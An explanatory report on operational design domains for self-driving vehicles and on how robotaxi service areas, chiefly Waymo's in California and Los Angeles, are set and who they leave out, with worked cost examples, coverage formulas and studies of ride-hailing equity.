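# Operating limits of autonomous systems and who is left out: robotaxis, delivery and broadband

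## What is an operational design domain, and how does it differ from a service area?

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the full set of conditions in which a vehicle's automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive it, is designed to work. These conditions include roads, speeds, weather, hours and places. The term applies to delivery machines and to robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver. The company running the vehicles then chooses a service area, the places within those conditions where it offers rides or deliveries, so some people live where they can order the service and others do not. Similar boundaries appeared earlier in same-day delivery and home broadband. Arguments about who is left out often go wrong at the start because companies, regulators and newspapers use "ODD" to mean several different things.

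### The definition

The usual definition comes from *J3016* (2018), which sorts driving automation into six levels and is published by SAE International, a body of automotive engineers. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a given system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These include any limits of environment, geography and time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. SAE revised the document in April 2021, and ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is the technically equivalent international edition.

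A system has one ODD, which can combine many conditions, and the system is inside it only while all of them are true. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) expresses this in logic, using the example of a simple system that may drive on motorways when no pedestrians are present, at up to 60 km/h. Each condition is true or false at a given time *t* and location (*x*, *y*). Location is therefore only one input. If a pedestrian walks onto the motorway, the car is outside its ODD even though it is still on the same road.

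Shakeri also complains that SAE never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", and points out that an ODD belongs to one system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change. Any claim that a neighbourhood is outside an ODD therefore has to specify which company's vehicle and which stage of development it refers to.

### What a developer writes down

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known by its number, 34503, is the international standard for specifying an ODD. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) asks developers to describe conditions under three headings:

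- **Scenery** is everything fixed in place: road types, lanes, junctions, signs, and zones such as school zones or geofenced areas.
- **Environment** is weather, airborne particles, light and data connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are the things that move, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself.

ISO wants boundaries that a machine can check. A system that copes only with light rain, for example, should have an ODD that specifies light rain, under 2.5 mm an hour. Conditions can also depend on each other, as with a top speed of 70 km/h that drops to 40 km/h in the rain. The manufacturer decides where to put the boundary, but broad wording commits the developer to more conditions. An ODD that names a general category includes everything in that category, and one that names a zone includes everything in the zone except what the developer expressly excludes.

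Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) is a real example for city robotaxis and covers the company's driverless cars in California. Waymo wrote it for state regulators and did not use ISO's format, but its entries fit easily under ISO's headings.

| ISO heading | Condition | Waymo's entry for California |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Roads | All types that ride-hailing or goods delivery can reach, including freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
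| Scenery | Speed limits | All |
| Scenery | Zone | The areas shaded on two maps, one of Northern and one of Southern California |
| Environment | Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Environment | Light | All hours, day and night |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | No separate entry |

Apart from snow and ice, the only entry in the table that excludes anyone is the map. The statement also has no numbers, such as a rainfall rate or fog density, so an outsider cannot tell from it how the cars would cope with a particular storm. Waymo also reserves the right to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather, so the conditions in force on a given evening may be narrower than the published ODD.

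### Why Level 4 has limits and Level 5 has none

SAE's levels run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5. Up to Level 2, the person still does part of the driving and must supervise. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4, the system drives and handles its own failures without a person ready to take over, but only within its ODD. Level 5 has the same capabilities with no ODD limits.

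The limits at Level 4 depend on what the technology can do and what its developers can demonstrate. In its guidance, the University of York asks developers to show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Developers who cannot show this may have to narrow the conditions. A small ODD makes all of this easier. SAE notes that airport shuttles on closed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, so the label alone is a poor guide to how much of a city a vehicle can reach.

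SAE defines Level 5 as having an unlimited ODD, and ISO treats it the same way. "Unlimited" means every road condition that a human driver could manage within the system's region of the world, so a Level 5 car would still pull over and wait in a white-out or on a flooded road. A robotaxi that avoids snowy streets that ordinary drivers get through is Level 4, however well it drives the rest of the year.

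### When conditions leave the domain

Conditions can change, for instance when rain gets heavier or a sensor fails, so ISO expects the system to keep comparing them with its ODD and to detect an approaching boundary early enough to act. The system can then switch to a reduced mode, such as a lower speed. A Level 3 system can ask the person to take over. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, which in practice means stopping somewhere that lowers the risk of a crash. Waymo designs its cars to do this whenever they meet conditions outside their operating limits.

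The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), asks whether a car that stops in a live traffic lane can count as having reached a minimal risk condition. Under SAE's definition, the answer depends partly on what the system can still do. A car that has lost its sensors in a collision with a deer, and cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, would satisfy the definition by stopping where it is. Smith would add an *expected* minimal risk condition, which would require the car to stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road, or some part of the vehicle other than the driving system, prevents it. A broken driveshaft would therefore excuse stopping in a lane, but a loss of sensors would not. Without this requirement, Smith argues, any system that reliably stops would qualify as Level 4, and Level 3 would cease to exist.

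This also affects people who never ride in these cars. When Waymo sought approval to carry paying passengers in San Diego, the city's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks, citing a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records the objection, which staff ruled outside the scope of the review. But staff separately asked Waymo for more detail on how it protects riders during disruptions.

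### Three boundaries that people confuse

The manufacturer defines the ODD based on its own engineering and testing, and the public gets only a summary. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, offers a common vocabulary for such summaries in its *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020), but companies don't have to use it.

The **permitted area** is where a regulator allows the operator to run driverless vehicles. In California, the company names its ODD in an application, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues a permit if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, so the DMV approves a boundary that the company proposed. The Public Utilities Commission then decides separately whether the company may charge fares, after reviewing its passenger safety plan. The permitted area is the best documented of the three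 boundaries, with public maps and approval letters. Waymo confuses the terms by labeling its map of this area an "Operational Design Domain Map", although the map shows only the geographic part of the ODD and leaves out the weather.

The **service area** is where customers can order a ride. The operator chooses it, and customers can see its outline in the app, but the company's reasons for its shape are mostly private. An operator may have permission to run in an area long before it offers service there. On November 21, 2025, the DMV enlarged Waymo's permitted area to include the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, CBS News reported. Waymo gave no timetable for serving it, and received permission to charge fares there almost nine months later, on August 14, 2026. According to eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California*, the company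 said deployment would still take time while it set up depots, charging and other local infrastructure. Waymo also validates its system in each new area before starting driverless operation. A Napa resident could therefore live in the permitted area for months without being able to order a car, for reasons unrelated to whether the software can handle Napa's roads.

A fourth term, **geofence**, means a software boundary that the vehicle will not cross on its own. Operators use it to enforce any of these limits on the car itself. It doesn't have to match the service area exactly, since a company may let empty cars drive to a depot outside that area.

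All of these lines are drawn on maps that don't show time of day or weather. Someone who lives well inside the service area can still be without a ride on a given night because the road is icy or the operator has pulled its cars back for the evening. A system designed for daylight would leave the same address unserved every night. Counting everyone inside the line therefore gives the number of people the operator serves under good conditions, which is too high for a bad night.

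### Coverage and use

**Coverage** is whether a person can order the service at home, and **use** is whether they do. Waymo requires account holders in California to be at least 18, so a 16-year-old inside the service area counts as covered on most maps but cannot open an account. Price, not having a smartphone, or owning a car can also keep covered adults from using the service.

Researchers usually compare coverage by laying the service area over census tracts, small statistical districts of a few thousand people for which the US Census Bureau publishes income and race. For a group *g*, such as low-income residents, the covered share is

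C(g) = Σ s(t) × P(g,t) ÷ Σ P(g,t)

where P(g,t) is the number of people in the group living in tract *t*, s(t) is the fraction of the tract inside the line, and both sums run over every tract in the comparison region. Take an invented city of 1,000,000 people, 200,000 of them on low incomes. If the service area takes in 600,000 residents and 90,000 of those on low incomes, it covers 60% of the city and 45% of its low-income residents. Put the other way round, low-income people are 20% of the city and 15% of those covered.

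The choice of comparison region can change the result. A figure measured against the whole city reflects both the regulator's limits and the company's, while one measured against only the permitted area comes closer to the operator's own choice. Preparing the data can also introduce errors. *Analyzing Access to Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) Locations in California* (2026), a study of public offices that uses ZIP areas instead of tracts, had to convert published income percentages into household counts. It also had to treat Hispanic origin as overlapping with race, because adding it to the race categories would count people twice. The coverage, income and race files were three separate lists, so the study computed every table on a single set of areas to keep the baselines comparable.

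Use is harder to measure. Researchers need trip records, phone data or surveys to estimate rides per resident, or the share of residents who ride, and compare tracts of different income. Trip records show where a ride began, which may be a hotel, hospital or office far from the rider's home. Phone data can get closer to the home address but do not sample everyone equally. *Planning for isolation* (2026), a study of movement in Brasília, matched nearly all of 357,901 phone users to census tracts and found that richer tracts were somewhat over-represented, while tracts with more nonwhite residents had slightly fewer devices per person. The paper judged the bias modest, and it made the segregation found in the study look smaller than it was. In a study of robotaxi use, the same bias could have the opposite effect, making riders look richer than they are.

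Even with good tract data, people very commonly make the mistake of inferring riders' incomes from the average income of the place where they live or board. Statisticians call this the ecological fallacy. Suppose a tract has 1,000 households, 900 earning $40,000 a year and 100 earning $140,000, for an average of $50,000. If the 100 richer households take all the robotaxi rides, a company could truthfully announce that its service is popular in a modest neighbourhood, although every household using it earns $140,000. Conversely, the riders boarding in a wealthy tract may be cleaners and nurses going home from work. Tract figures support claims about places, for example that the service area leaves out most low-income tracts, or that rides per resident are lower in them. Researchers can learn who is riding only from data on the riders themselves, such as a survey that asks for their household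 income.

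## How does a technical limit become a line that leaves some neighbourhoods out?

Two kinds of decision shape a robotaxi company's service area. Engineers decide which streets and weather the cars can handle, and managers decide which of those streets will bring in enough rides to pay for opening them. These decisions are easy to confuse because a district with difficult streets also costs more to open.

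### From a difficult street to a fixed cost

In 2022, Waymo's San Francisco test area left out downtown, in the city's north-eastern corner. Full Stack Economics' *This map perfectly explains why Waymo hasn't expanded faster* put a map of the test area beside one of Uber and Lyft trips, which showed that people took the most rides in the missing corner. A ride-hailing company with human drivers would have started there, and it is difficult to think of a commercial reason for Waymo to leave it out. The article guesses, plausibly, that Waymo did so because downtown's narrow streets are full of pedestrians, cyclists and construction crews, which makes them hard for software to handle.

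A snow limit can keep a company out of a whole city, but it is rarely a reason to serve one neighbourhood and not the next, which gets the same snow. According to Tech Brew's *Why some robotaxi companies are looking for their Goldilocks cities* (2022), Waymo wanted a first city that was fairly challenging but manageable, and Phoenix suited it partly because its roads have no snow or ice. When a service boundary separates two neighbourhoods in one city, the cause is more likely to be the streets or money.

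Even after the software can handle a kind of street, the company still has work to do in each place that has such streets. Mapping is an early step. Waymo described, in an older explanation of its zones, detailed maps that its cars use as a reference for spotting changes on the road. Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026), its January application to carry paying passengers in more of California, adds that staff study how people drive in a new area and which local laws apply, then update the software accordingly. Each new area also requires validation.

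The cars also need depots, chargers and a reliable data connection. Scott Moura, who researches autonomous vehicles at the University of California, says in Mass Transit's *Waymo announces huge expansion across Bay Area, but when will it start?* that a car that loses its connection may stall, and remote staff would then be unable to free it. A district with a patchy mobile signal may therefore need extra spending, or stay outside the service area, even if its streets are easy to drive.

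Most of this spending comes before the first ride and barely depends on how many rides follow. Mapping a district costs roughly the same whether 100 or 10,000 people ride there each day. Charging and remote support grow with the fleet, but the company needs some minimum of both to open. *Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits*, from the Eno Center for Transportation, a Washington think tank, argues that the high fixed costs of vehicles and digital infrastructure give robotaxis very different economics from human-driven ride-hailing, whose drivers bring their own cars and already know how to drive in the rain. Eno's summary does not estimate the cost of opening a district.

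That cost may be falling. Waymo (2025) wrote that its system could now navigate new cities safely and more quickly, citing its expansion from Phoenix to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo has an interest in saying so and gave no cost figures, but the pace of its expansion in late 2026 fits the claim.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Opening a district costs a company $2 million a year in mapping, validation, depots and support. Each trip contributes $4, which is what remains of the fare after the costs of that trip, such as electricity and cleaning. The yearly result for a district is

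365 × residents × trips per resident per day × $4 − $2,000,000

The company is considering two districts with the same population and the same kinds of street.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Trips per resident per day | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Trips per year | 730,000 | 292,000 |
| Contribution at $4 a trip | $2.92 million | $1.17 million |
| Fixed cost | $2 million | $2 million |
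| Result | gain of $0.92 million | loss of $0.83 million |

The company opens A and leaves out B. The cutoff is about 0.034 trips per resident per day, or one ride per person every 29 days. The rule doesn't include income or race. But if people in B ride less because they have less money, the map will follow income almost as closely as if someone had drawn it that way on purpose.

Either of two changes would bring service to B. If better software halved the fixed cost to $1 million, the company would make about $0.17 million a year in B and would open there without a subsidy. Or a city could pay the company about $2.85 for every trip in B, covering its loss of roughly $0.83 million a year. The lower fixed cost would open every district above 0.017 trips per resident per day, whereas the subsidy would open only B and would have to continue for as long as serving B lost money.

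The rule is crude because it gives every trip the same value, although a car in a spread-out district drives further between passengers. If each trip in B contributed $3, the loss would grow to $1.12 million. The rule also treats each district as a separate business. A company may open a loss-making district to win customers early or to please a regulator, and a depot in one district can serve the next, which makes neighbouring districts cheaper to open than distant ones.

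### What decides how many trips a district makes

Jobs strongly affect "trips per resident" because it counts every trip in the district, including those of people who live elsewhere. A district with a hospital and a few hotels can reach 0.05 while its own residents hardly ride. Income matters because people with more to spend can take a ride for convenience. Car ownership often reduces ridership. Full Stack Economics attributed the slow growth of Waymo's original suburban Phoenix service to weak demand, because almost everyone there had a car and its robotaxis therefore spent much of their time waiting or driving long distances to the next customer.

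The best evidence on income comes from human-driven ride-hailing. Transfers Magazine's *The Equalizer* describes an analysis of all 6.3 million Lyft trips taken to, from and within Los Angeles County between September and November 2016. People took more trips in dense neighbourhoods. After accounting for other neighbourhood characteristics, the researcher found no sign of less service in poorer neighbourhoods, and riders who lived in low-income and majority-Black neighbourhoods took more trips each. The strongest predictor was the share of households without a car, with each 10% increase associated with 7% more trips per user. Riders in majority-Asian and majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods took fewer trips, possibly because fewer people there had smartphones or bank accounts.

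These figures are per rider, while the rule in the example depends on trips per resident, so a neighbourhood with a few heavy users could still fall below the dividing point. But a poor, dense neighbourhood where few people own cars might easily be above it, and District B could be a comfortable suburb where every household has two cars. Whether a fixed-cost rule leaves out poorer people in a particular city depends on how income relates to density and jobs across its neighbourhoods.

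Density also affects how well a service works, through pickup times. *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness* (Ghili and Kumar, 2021) models a driver choosing where to work, who loses time waiting for a request and then driving to the passenger. Extra drivers in an area lengthen the wait for a request, which encourages drivers to spread out, but they also shorten the average pickup, which encourages drivers to bunch together. Pickups are shortest in dense areas, so drivers cluster there beyond what demand alone would justify, and the imbalance is worse for smaller companies.

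This is hard to test because records include only the rides people took, not the ones they wanted and couldn't get. Ghili and Kumar instead compare departures with arrivals, since someone who travels into a neighbourhood usually has to leave it again. If many people arrive by Lyft but few leave by Lyft, a car was probably too slow or too expensive when they wanted to go. In New York data for Uber, Lyft and Via from July 2017 to December 2019, departures per arrival were lower in quieter areas, and the gap was wider for the smaller companies. Ghili and Kumar estimate that a company needed about 3.3 to 3.6 million rides a month in the city to avoid this gap, a size Lyft reached around mid-2018.

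Robotaxis remove part of this problem because no driver chooses where to work. In Ghili and Kumar's model, a driver who leaves a quiet area makes pickups there longer for everyone else. Those longer pickups affect the platform but not the driver who left, so a platform would spread cars more evenly than drivers spread themselves. It still would not match supply fully to demand, because long pickups cost the platform money too. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi company with a small fleet that it fully controls should favour dense areas, though less than a company of the same size with human drivers.

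Past trip records can also understate demand in places with poor service. *Fairness-Enhancing Vehicle Rebalancing in the Ride-hailing System* (2024) describes a feedback loop that starts when companies send empty cars to areas where they expect requests, which is common practice. People elsewhere then wait longer and request fewer rides, so fewer cars go there, and service shifts towards richer areas. In New York, poorer areas already had lower recorded demand. A company that estimated District B's trips from such records might get 0.02 where better service would have produced a higher figure, and it would never find out if it never opened the district.

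Cheaper cars do not necessarily close the gap in service between neighbourhoods. *Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network* (2023) simulates a city in which lower vehicle costs put more idle cars in both busy and quiet areas, but busy areas gain more, so the gap in service quality widens. This is compatible with the worked example, where a lower cost brings District B in, because the simulation lowers the cost of the car in a city where every area already has service. Lower costs could bring more districts into the service area while leaving those at its edge with longer waits than the centre.

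### Why both ends of a trip matter

A robotaxi ride has to start and finish inside the approved area. According to Waymo's California application, riders cannot choose a destination outside that area, and the software will not create a route that leaves it. The service area is a second, usually tighter, limit on where customers can go.

A company can serve a trip only if it both starts and ends inside the service area, so the share of trips it can serve is smaller than the share of places it covers. Suppose that a service area contains half of the places where trips in a city begin or end, and that the two ends of a trip are independent of each other. Half of trips start inside the area, and half of those also end inside it, so the company can serve only about a quarter of trips. In general, covering a share *c* of trip ends makes about *c*² of trips possible, which is 64% for a service area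 with 80% of trip ends and 4% for one with 20%.

Real trips are not independent, because people make many short journeys near home. A compact service area therefore usually captures more trips than the formula suggests. A company can also increase its share by including the places where many trips end. Leaving one out loses many trips. In 2022, for example, Waymo's Phoenix service did not go to the main airport, one of the few places a suburban car owner might take a taxi to.

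The formula also shows why a service area becomes easier to extend as it grows. Going from 10% to 20% of trip ends raises the share of possible trips from 1% to 4%, while going from 50% to 60% raises it from 25% to 36%, because the new district connects to a larger area already served.

District B shows the difference this can make. Suppose its residents would each take 0.04 trips a day if they could go anywhere in the city, but half the places they want to go are still outside the line. The company would see only 0.02 trips and lose $0.83 million. If it later covered the rest of the city, the same residents would take 0.04 trips, and B would gain about $0.34 million a year. The order in which a company opens districts therefore affects which ones look worth opening, and a district beyond an unopened area may have to wait for that area to open first.

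Someone who lives outside the service area and works inside it can't take a robotaxi to work or back, because one end of each trip is outside the area. A tourist staying downtown in the same area can use robotaxis for nearly everything.

### What a profit-maximising network looks like

The worked example opens whole districts. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?*, by the MIT researchers Li and Zardini (2026), addresses the same question street by street. It considers together which streets an operator should prepare for driverless cars and which passengers it should carry on them to make the most profit.

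For every street segment *e*, the model decides whether to prepare it, written x(e) = 1 if so and 0 if not, and how many passengers to carry along it, y(e). It then maximises

Σ β(e) × y(e)

where β(e) is the profit from carrying one passenger along that segment. Several constraints apply:

- The total cost of preparing streets cannot exceed an infrastructure budget.
- The total time cars spend carrying passengers cannot exceed the available vehicle-hours, which depend on the size of the fleet.
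- Cars can use only prepared streets, and only up to each street's capacity.
- No route may take longer than a set limit for its start and end points.

The operator can turn passengers away, since the model requires it to serve at most the existing demand. Unlike the worked example, the model also limits the operator's budget, so the operator may leave out a street that would pay for itself and spend the money on one that pays better.

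Li and Zardini used New York Taxi and Limousine Commission trip records for May 2024, keeping only trips that began and ended in Manhattan, about 200,000 a day. Their road map had roughly 4,300 junctions and 7,000 one-way segments. They assumed the operator had a $600,000 infrastructure budget and 16,000 vehicle-hours a day, equivalent to about 670 cars carrying passengers around the clock. They solved the problem separately for each of the month's 31 days.

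The best network left out many local streets and concentrated on the corridors that carried the most passengers. It also changed little from day to day. More than 90% of the street segments in any day's solution appeared on over 25 of the 31 days. An operator could therefore plan a network once and keep it for a while. This also suggests that a street left out one day would probably still be left out a few days later.

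Part of this result may come from how the data record trips. The commission divides Manhattan into 63 zones and gives only the zones where each trip starts and ends. Li and Zardini placed every trip end at the junction nearest the middle of its zone. No trip in the model starts or ends anywhere else, so the operator loses very little by leaving out side streets away from those 63 points. Real passengers want to reach their own doors, and a model with exact addresses would probably keep more local streets. The finding that the main corridors are stable is more convincing than the finding that the network can be sparse.

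Li and Zardini also varied the budgets for cars and for prepared streets. Preparing more streets added little profit when the fleet was small, because there were too few cars to use them, and adding cars also added little when few streets were prepared. When both were plentiful, road capacity became the limit. So if a company had too few cars, a city that pressed it to open more streets would get very little extra service.

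The left-turn test comes closest to an operating limit. Left turns across oncoming traffic are a common cause of crashes at junctions, so Li and Zardini capped the total number the fleet could make. Their map did not show which turns had their own signal, so they treated every left turn as risky. A tight cap sharply reduced both trips served and profit, and loosening it helped until extra turns made little difference. This cautious rule made some trips impossible or not worth taking, even though every street remained drivable. An operator could honestly call this a safety limit, but the operator would still have decided how tight to make the cap.

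The study has no variable for who lives on a street or how much they earn, so it cannot show whether the most profitable network leaves out poorer people. It covers only Manhattan, which is unusually dense, and omits waiting times and the miles robotaxis drive without a passenger. Including those would probably make quiet areas look worse, since cars have to travel to them empty.

### Four tests for telling technical limits from commercial choices

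Companies often have both a technical and a commercial reason for drawing the same line, because spending more on mapping and testing can overcome many technical limits. Four tests, based mostly on public information, help show which reason matters more. They work almost as well for Amazon's 2016 delivery map or for broadband over copper telephone lines, which slows with distance.

One test of whether a service boundary reflects a technical limit is whether it moved without new technology. In October 2026, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new service across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*) and rolled it out over about a week. It extended the Los Angeles area south to Torrance and nearly doubled coverage on the east side of Orlando. In San Diego it added La Jolla, University City and Clairemont, an expansion that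 The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026) put at 80%. Waymo already ran cars without drivers in all five markets. The cars could probably already handle the streets of Torrance the week before service began there.

California's records are consistent with this. The permitted area began in 2023 with San Francisco and part of San Mateo County, and regulators added parts of Los Angeles in 2024, San José in 2025 and then most of the state's large urban areas. The map grew enormously between March and November 2025, but Waymo told regulators that everything else in its operational design domain, including the entries for roads, speeds and weather, was unchanged. This evidence is limited because outsiders cannot see software updates or validation results, and a company may have finished months of testing just before the line moved. Limits can also tighten for technical reasons. eWeek reported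 that after Waymo cars drove into construction zones, the company recalled almost its entire fleet and its cars temporarily stopped using highways.

Another test is whether the vehicles already drive in the excluded area or have permission to. The strongest evidence is a robotaxi that regularly passes through a neighbourhood on its way to a depot but won't pick anyone up there. Permission is weaker but still useful evidence. The enlarged permitted area in Waymo's application includes Oakland, Berkeley, Long Beach, Anaheim and Chula Vista. On the day the company received its final approval, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* that Waymo would expand gradually and concentrate first on San Diego.

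For someone in Oakland that August, the obstacles were validation, local infrastructure and Waymo's decision about which city to serve first. The law already allowed the service, and Waymo had told the state that its cars were designed for all types of road there. The city could not refuse. When San Diego's transit agency asked for local control, Waymo replied that the state had already declined to give cities a veto, according to the California Public Utilities Commission. Anyone applying this test needs to check which area a map shows, because Waymo uses "service area" in its application to mean the permitted area.

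It also helps to compare the excluded streets with the included ones. In 2022, downtown San Francisco had narrower streets and far more people on foot than the areas Waymo served, so a technical explanation for excluding it was plausible. If the streets on both sides of a line have similar speed limits, widths, junctions and traffic, the reason is more likely to be money. A researcher can match street segments on these features and then check whether the income of nearby residents still predicts which ones the company serves. Even a close match can miss something that affects the service, such as weak mobile coverage or a long drive to the nearest charger. The two districts in the worked example would look identical in this comparison, and the company would be leaving B out for entirely commercial reasons.

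The last test is whether human-driven rivals serve the area. In 2016, Lyft reached census tracts with 99.8% of the population of Los Angeles County. A robotaxi company that leaves out a neighbourhood with plenty of Lyft trips cannot easily say that nobody there wants a ride. It can still truthfully say that the rides would not cover its costs because, unlike a Lyft driver, it has to map a neighbourhood before serving it. If Lyft and Uber drivers also rarely go there, low demand is a likely explanation, though drivers may avoid an area for other reasons.

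This test will become less reliable if robotaxis push human drivers out. UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum* describes a simulation of New York by Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin, based on 1.1 million midday trips from January 2020. With 13,000 human-driven cars, 93% of people who asked for a ride got one. With 9,000 driverless cars and no human drivers, 84% did. During the simulated changeover, the platform gave driverless cars priority and placed them in the busiest areas, and some human drivers quit because they earned less. Service fell by about 5% in Times Square and 13% in Stapleton, on Staten Island. Waits grew by about a minute in Times Square and by an average of 20 minutes in some outlying areas, the longest wait the simulation allows. A researcher who later found few human drivers in Stapleton might attribute this to low demand there, even though robotaxis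 in Manhattan were part of the cause.

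## Where do robotaxis operate, and who lives inside the line?

By late October 2026, Waymo was carrying passengers without drivers in 15 US metropolitan areas and selling more than 500,000 rides a week, according to *Waymo Expands Into South Bay* (2026). Eleven months earlier it operated in five, and Axios (2025) found robotaxis common in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco but still a novelty elsewhere. The cars serve only part of each metropolitan area.

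### Cities, dates and square miles

Vital City's *Methodology* (2026), which documents a map of Waymo's cities, gives the date of each opening up to May 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, adds Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the total to 14 cities at the start of September. The April areas below are estimates from Electrek's *Waymo expands robotaxi coverage more than 20%* (2026), except Nashville's, which is its area at launch.

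| Area | Open to the public | Square miles, April 2026 | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2020 | 315 | |
| San Francisco Bay Area | June 2024 | 260 | Over 330 in May, more in October |
| Los Angeles | November 2024 | 120 | South to Torrance in October |
| Austin | March 2025 | 90–130 | Expansion announced in May |
| Atlanta | June 2025 | 65 | Expansion announced in May |
| Miami | January 2026 | 60 | Expansion announced in May |
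| Dallas | February 2026 | 50 | |
| Houston | February 2026 | 25 | Expansion announced in May |
| San Antonio | February 2026 | 60 | |
| Orlando | February 2026 | 60 | East side nearly doubled in October |
| Nashville | April 2026 | 60 | About 80 in October |
| San Diego | September 2026 | | Up 80% in the autumn |
| Denver, Tampa | September 2026 | | |

Electrek put the total at about 1,100 square miles in April and over 1,400 in May. The October expansion that Lambert described would bring it to roughly 1,650, not counting the areas where service started in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Some of the new territory is for outings. In *Waymo Expands Service Area In Nashville, Now 80 Square Miles*, Byrom (2026) names the zoo and a shopping mall among the places riders can now reach.

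The size of a service area is a poor guide to how easily someone can get a ride. Tesla's service area in Austin reached about 245 square miles in the spring of 2026, twice the size of Waymo's in Los Angeles, but Electrek counted only about 44 cars in it, or one for every 5.6 square miles. Waymo had some 3,000 cars for its 1,400 square miles, more than two per square mile. Tesla's customers waited over 15 minutes on average, compared with 5.7 minutes for Waymo's. Most Tesla rides still had a safety driver on board, so they did not yet count as robotaxi rides in the strict sense. Tesla's Houston area then grew from about 25 square miles in April to about 250 in October, according to Lambert's figures. Amazon's Zoox, a smaller operator, began offering free rides around the Las Vegas Strip in September 2025.

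Waymo's cars are also spread unevenly. California is the only state with a regulator that collects fleet numbers, and Vital City quotes an August 2025 filing that lists 1,429 Waymo vehicles, 875 of them assigned to the San Francisco terminal. Waymo then served about 130 square miles of the Bay Area and 120 of Los Angeles. It therefore had nearly seven cars per square mile around San Francisco and fewer than five in Los Angeles, even if all its other California cars were there. In Atlanta and Austin, where riders book through Uber, Axios reported that riders who insisted on a robotaxi waited longer because there were so few.

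State law keeps driverless cars out of some places regardless of what the company wants. Vital City lists New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey as effectively barring commercial service. Waymo tested eight cars in New York City with people behind the wheel until its permits expired on March 31, 2026. Most households in the city own no car, and in the Lyft data from Los Angeles, not owning a car was the best predictor of heavy use. The law therefore excludes some of the most likely customers in the country, rich and poor.

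### Los Angeles, from Santa Monica to Torrance

Los Angeles has the best-documented boundary. In October 2022, Waymo announced Los Angeles as its next city, describing a metropolitan area of about 13 million people with a ride-hailing market worth $2 billion (Waymo, 2022). It also listed driving difficulties, including narrow streets, many left turns across traffic and blinding sunsets on the east–west roads.

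| Date | Square miles | What the service area took in |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 63 | Downtown to Santa Monica, for selected riders |
| August 2024 | 79 | Playa Vista, Marina del Rey, Mar Vista, parts of Chinatown, more of Westlake, Hollywood and Westwood |
| November 2024 | Nearly 80 | The same area, open to everyone |
| Spring 2025 | About 90 | South to Inglewood |
| June 2025 | Over 120 | Playa del Rey, Ladera Heights, Echo Park, Silver Lake, all of Sunset Boulevard |
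| October 2026 | Not published | Manhattan Beach, Redondo Beach, Torrance |

The first figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo to launch robotaxi service in Los Angeles, but no freeway driving* (2024). The second adds the 16 square miles reported in Waymo's *We've expanded the LA service area* (2024). The 90 square miles come from FOX LA's *Waymo's driverless cars are coming to these LA neighborhoods this week*, and the 120 square miles from Axios' *Waymo grows Bay Area and LA service zones*. Los Angeles County has about 4,060 square miles of land, much of it mountain and desert, so even the June 2025 area covered only about 3% of it.

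When Waymo's Los Angeles service opened to everyone in November 2024, its boundary did not follow income closely. InsideEVs' *Anyone In Los Angeles Can Now Take A Waymo Driverless Taxi* lists Silver Lake, Echo Park, East Hollywood, Ladera Heights, Brentwood and El Segundo as outside it. Brentwood is among the city's richest districts, and Ladera Heights is one of the most prosperous mostly Black communities in the country, but East Hollywood is a low-income district where most people rent. The districts inside also varied, and included Santa Monica, Century City and much of Westlake, a crowded, poor and mostly Latino district next to downtown.

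Adding Inglewood changed the mix of people living inside the robotaxi service area. In Census Bureau surveys from the early 2020s, the city's median household income was below $75,000, compared with more than $80,000 in the county and more than $100,000 in Santa Monica. About half its residents are Latino and roughly four in ten are Black. The service area reached Inglewood before Ladera Heights, its richer neighbour.

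The October 2026 expansion reached better-off cities. Median household income is above $150,000 in Manhattan Beach, where most residents are white, and above $100,000 in Redondo Beach and Torrance. Torrance has no racial majority, and Asian and white residents each make up more than a third of its population. These figures cover whole cities, and the people who ride there may differ.

### Did Waymo leave out South and East Los Angeles?

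Critics have said since Waymo launched in Los Angeles that its service area favors wealthier neighborhoods. Moulds makes the most specific version of this argument in *How Do Self-Driving Vehicles Like Waymo Impact Urban Mobility*, a paper written at UCLA. It argues that Waymo serves affluent, well-connected districts such as Beverly Hills and Century City and leaves out South and East Los Angeles, where many low-income people and displaced Native Americans live. Moulds compared a published map of Waymo's coverage with a map of income by census tract and judged by eye that they matched. The paper suggests infrastructure, demand or commercial viability as reasons.

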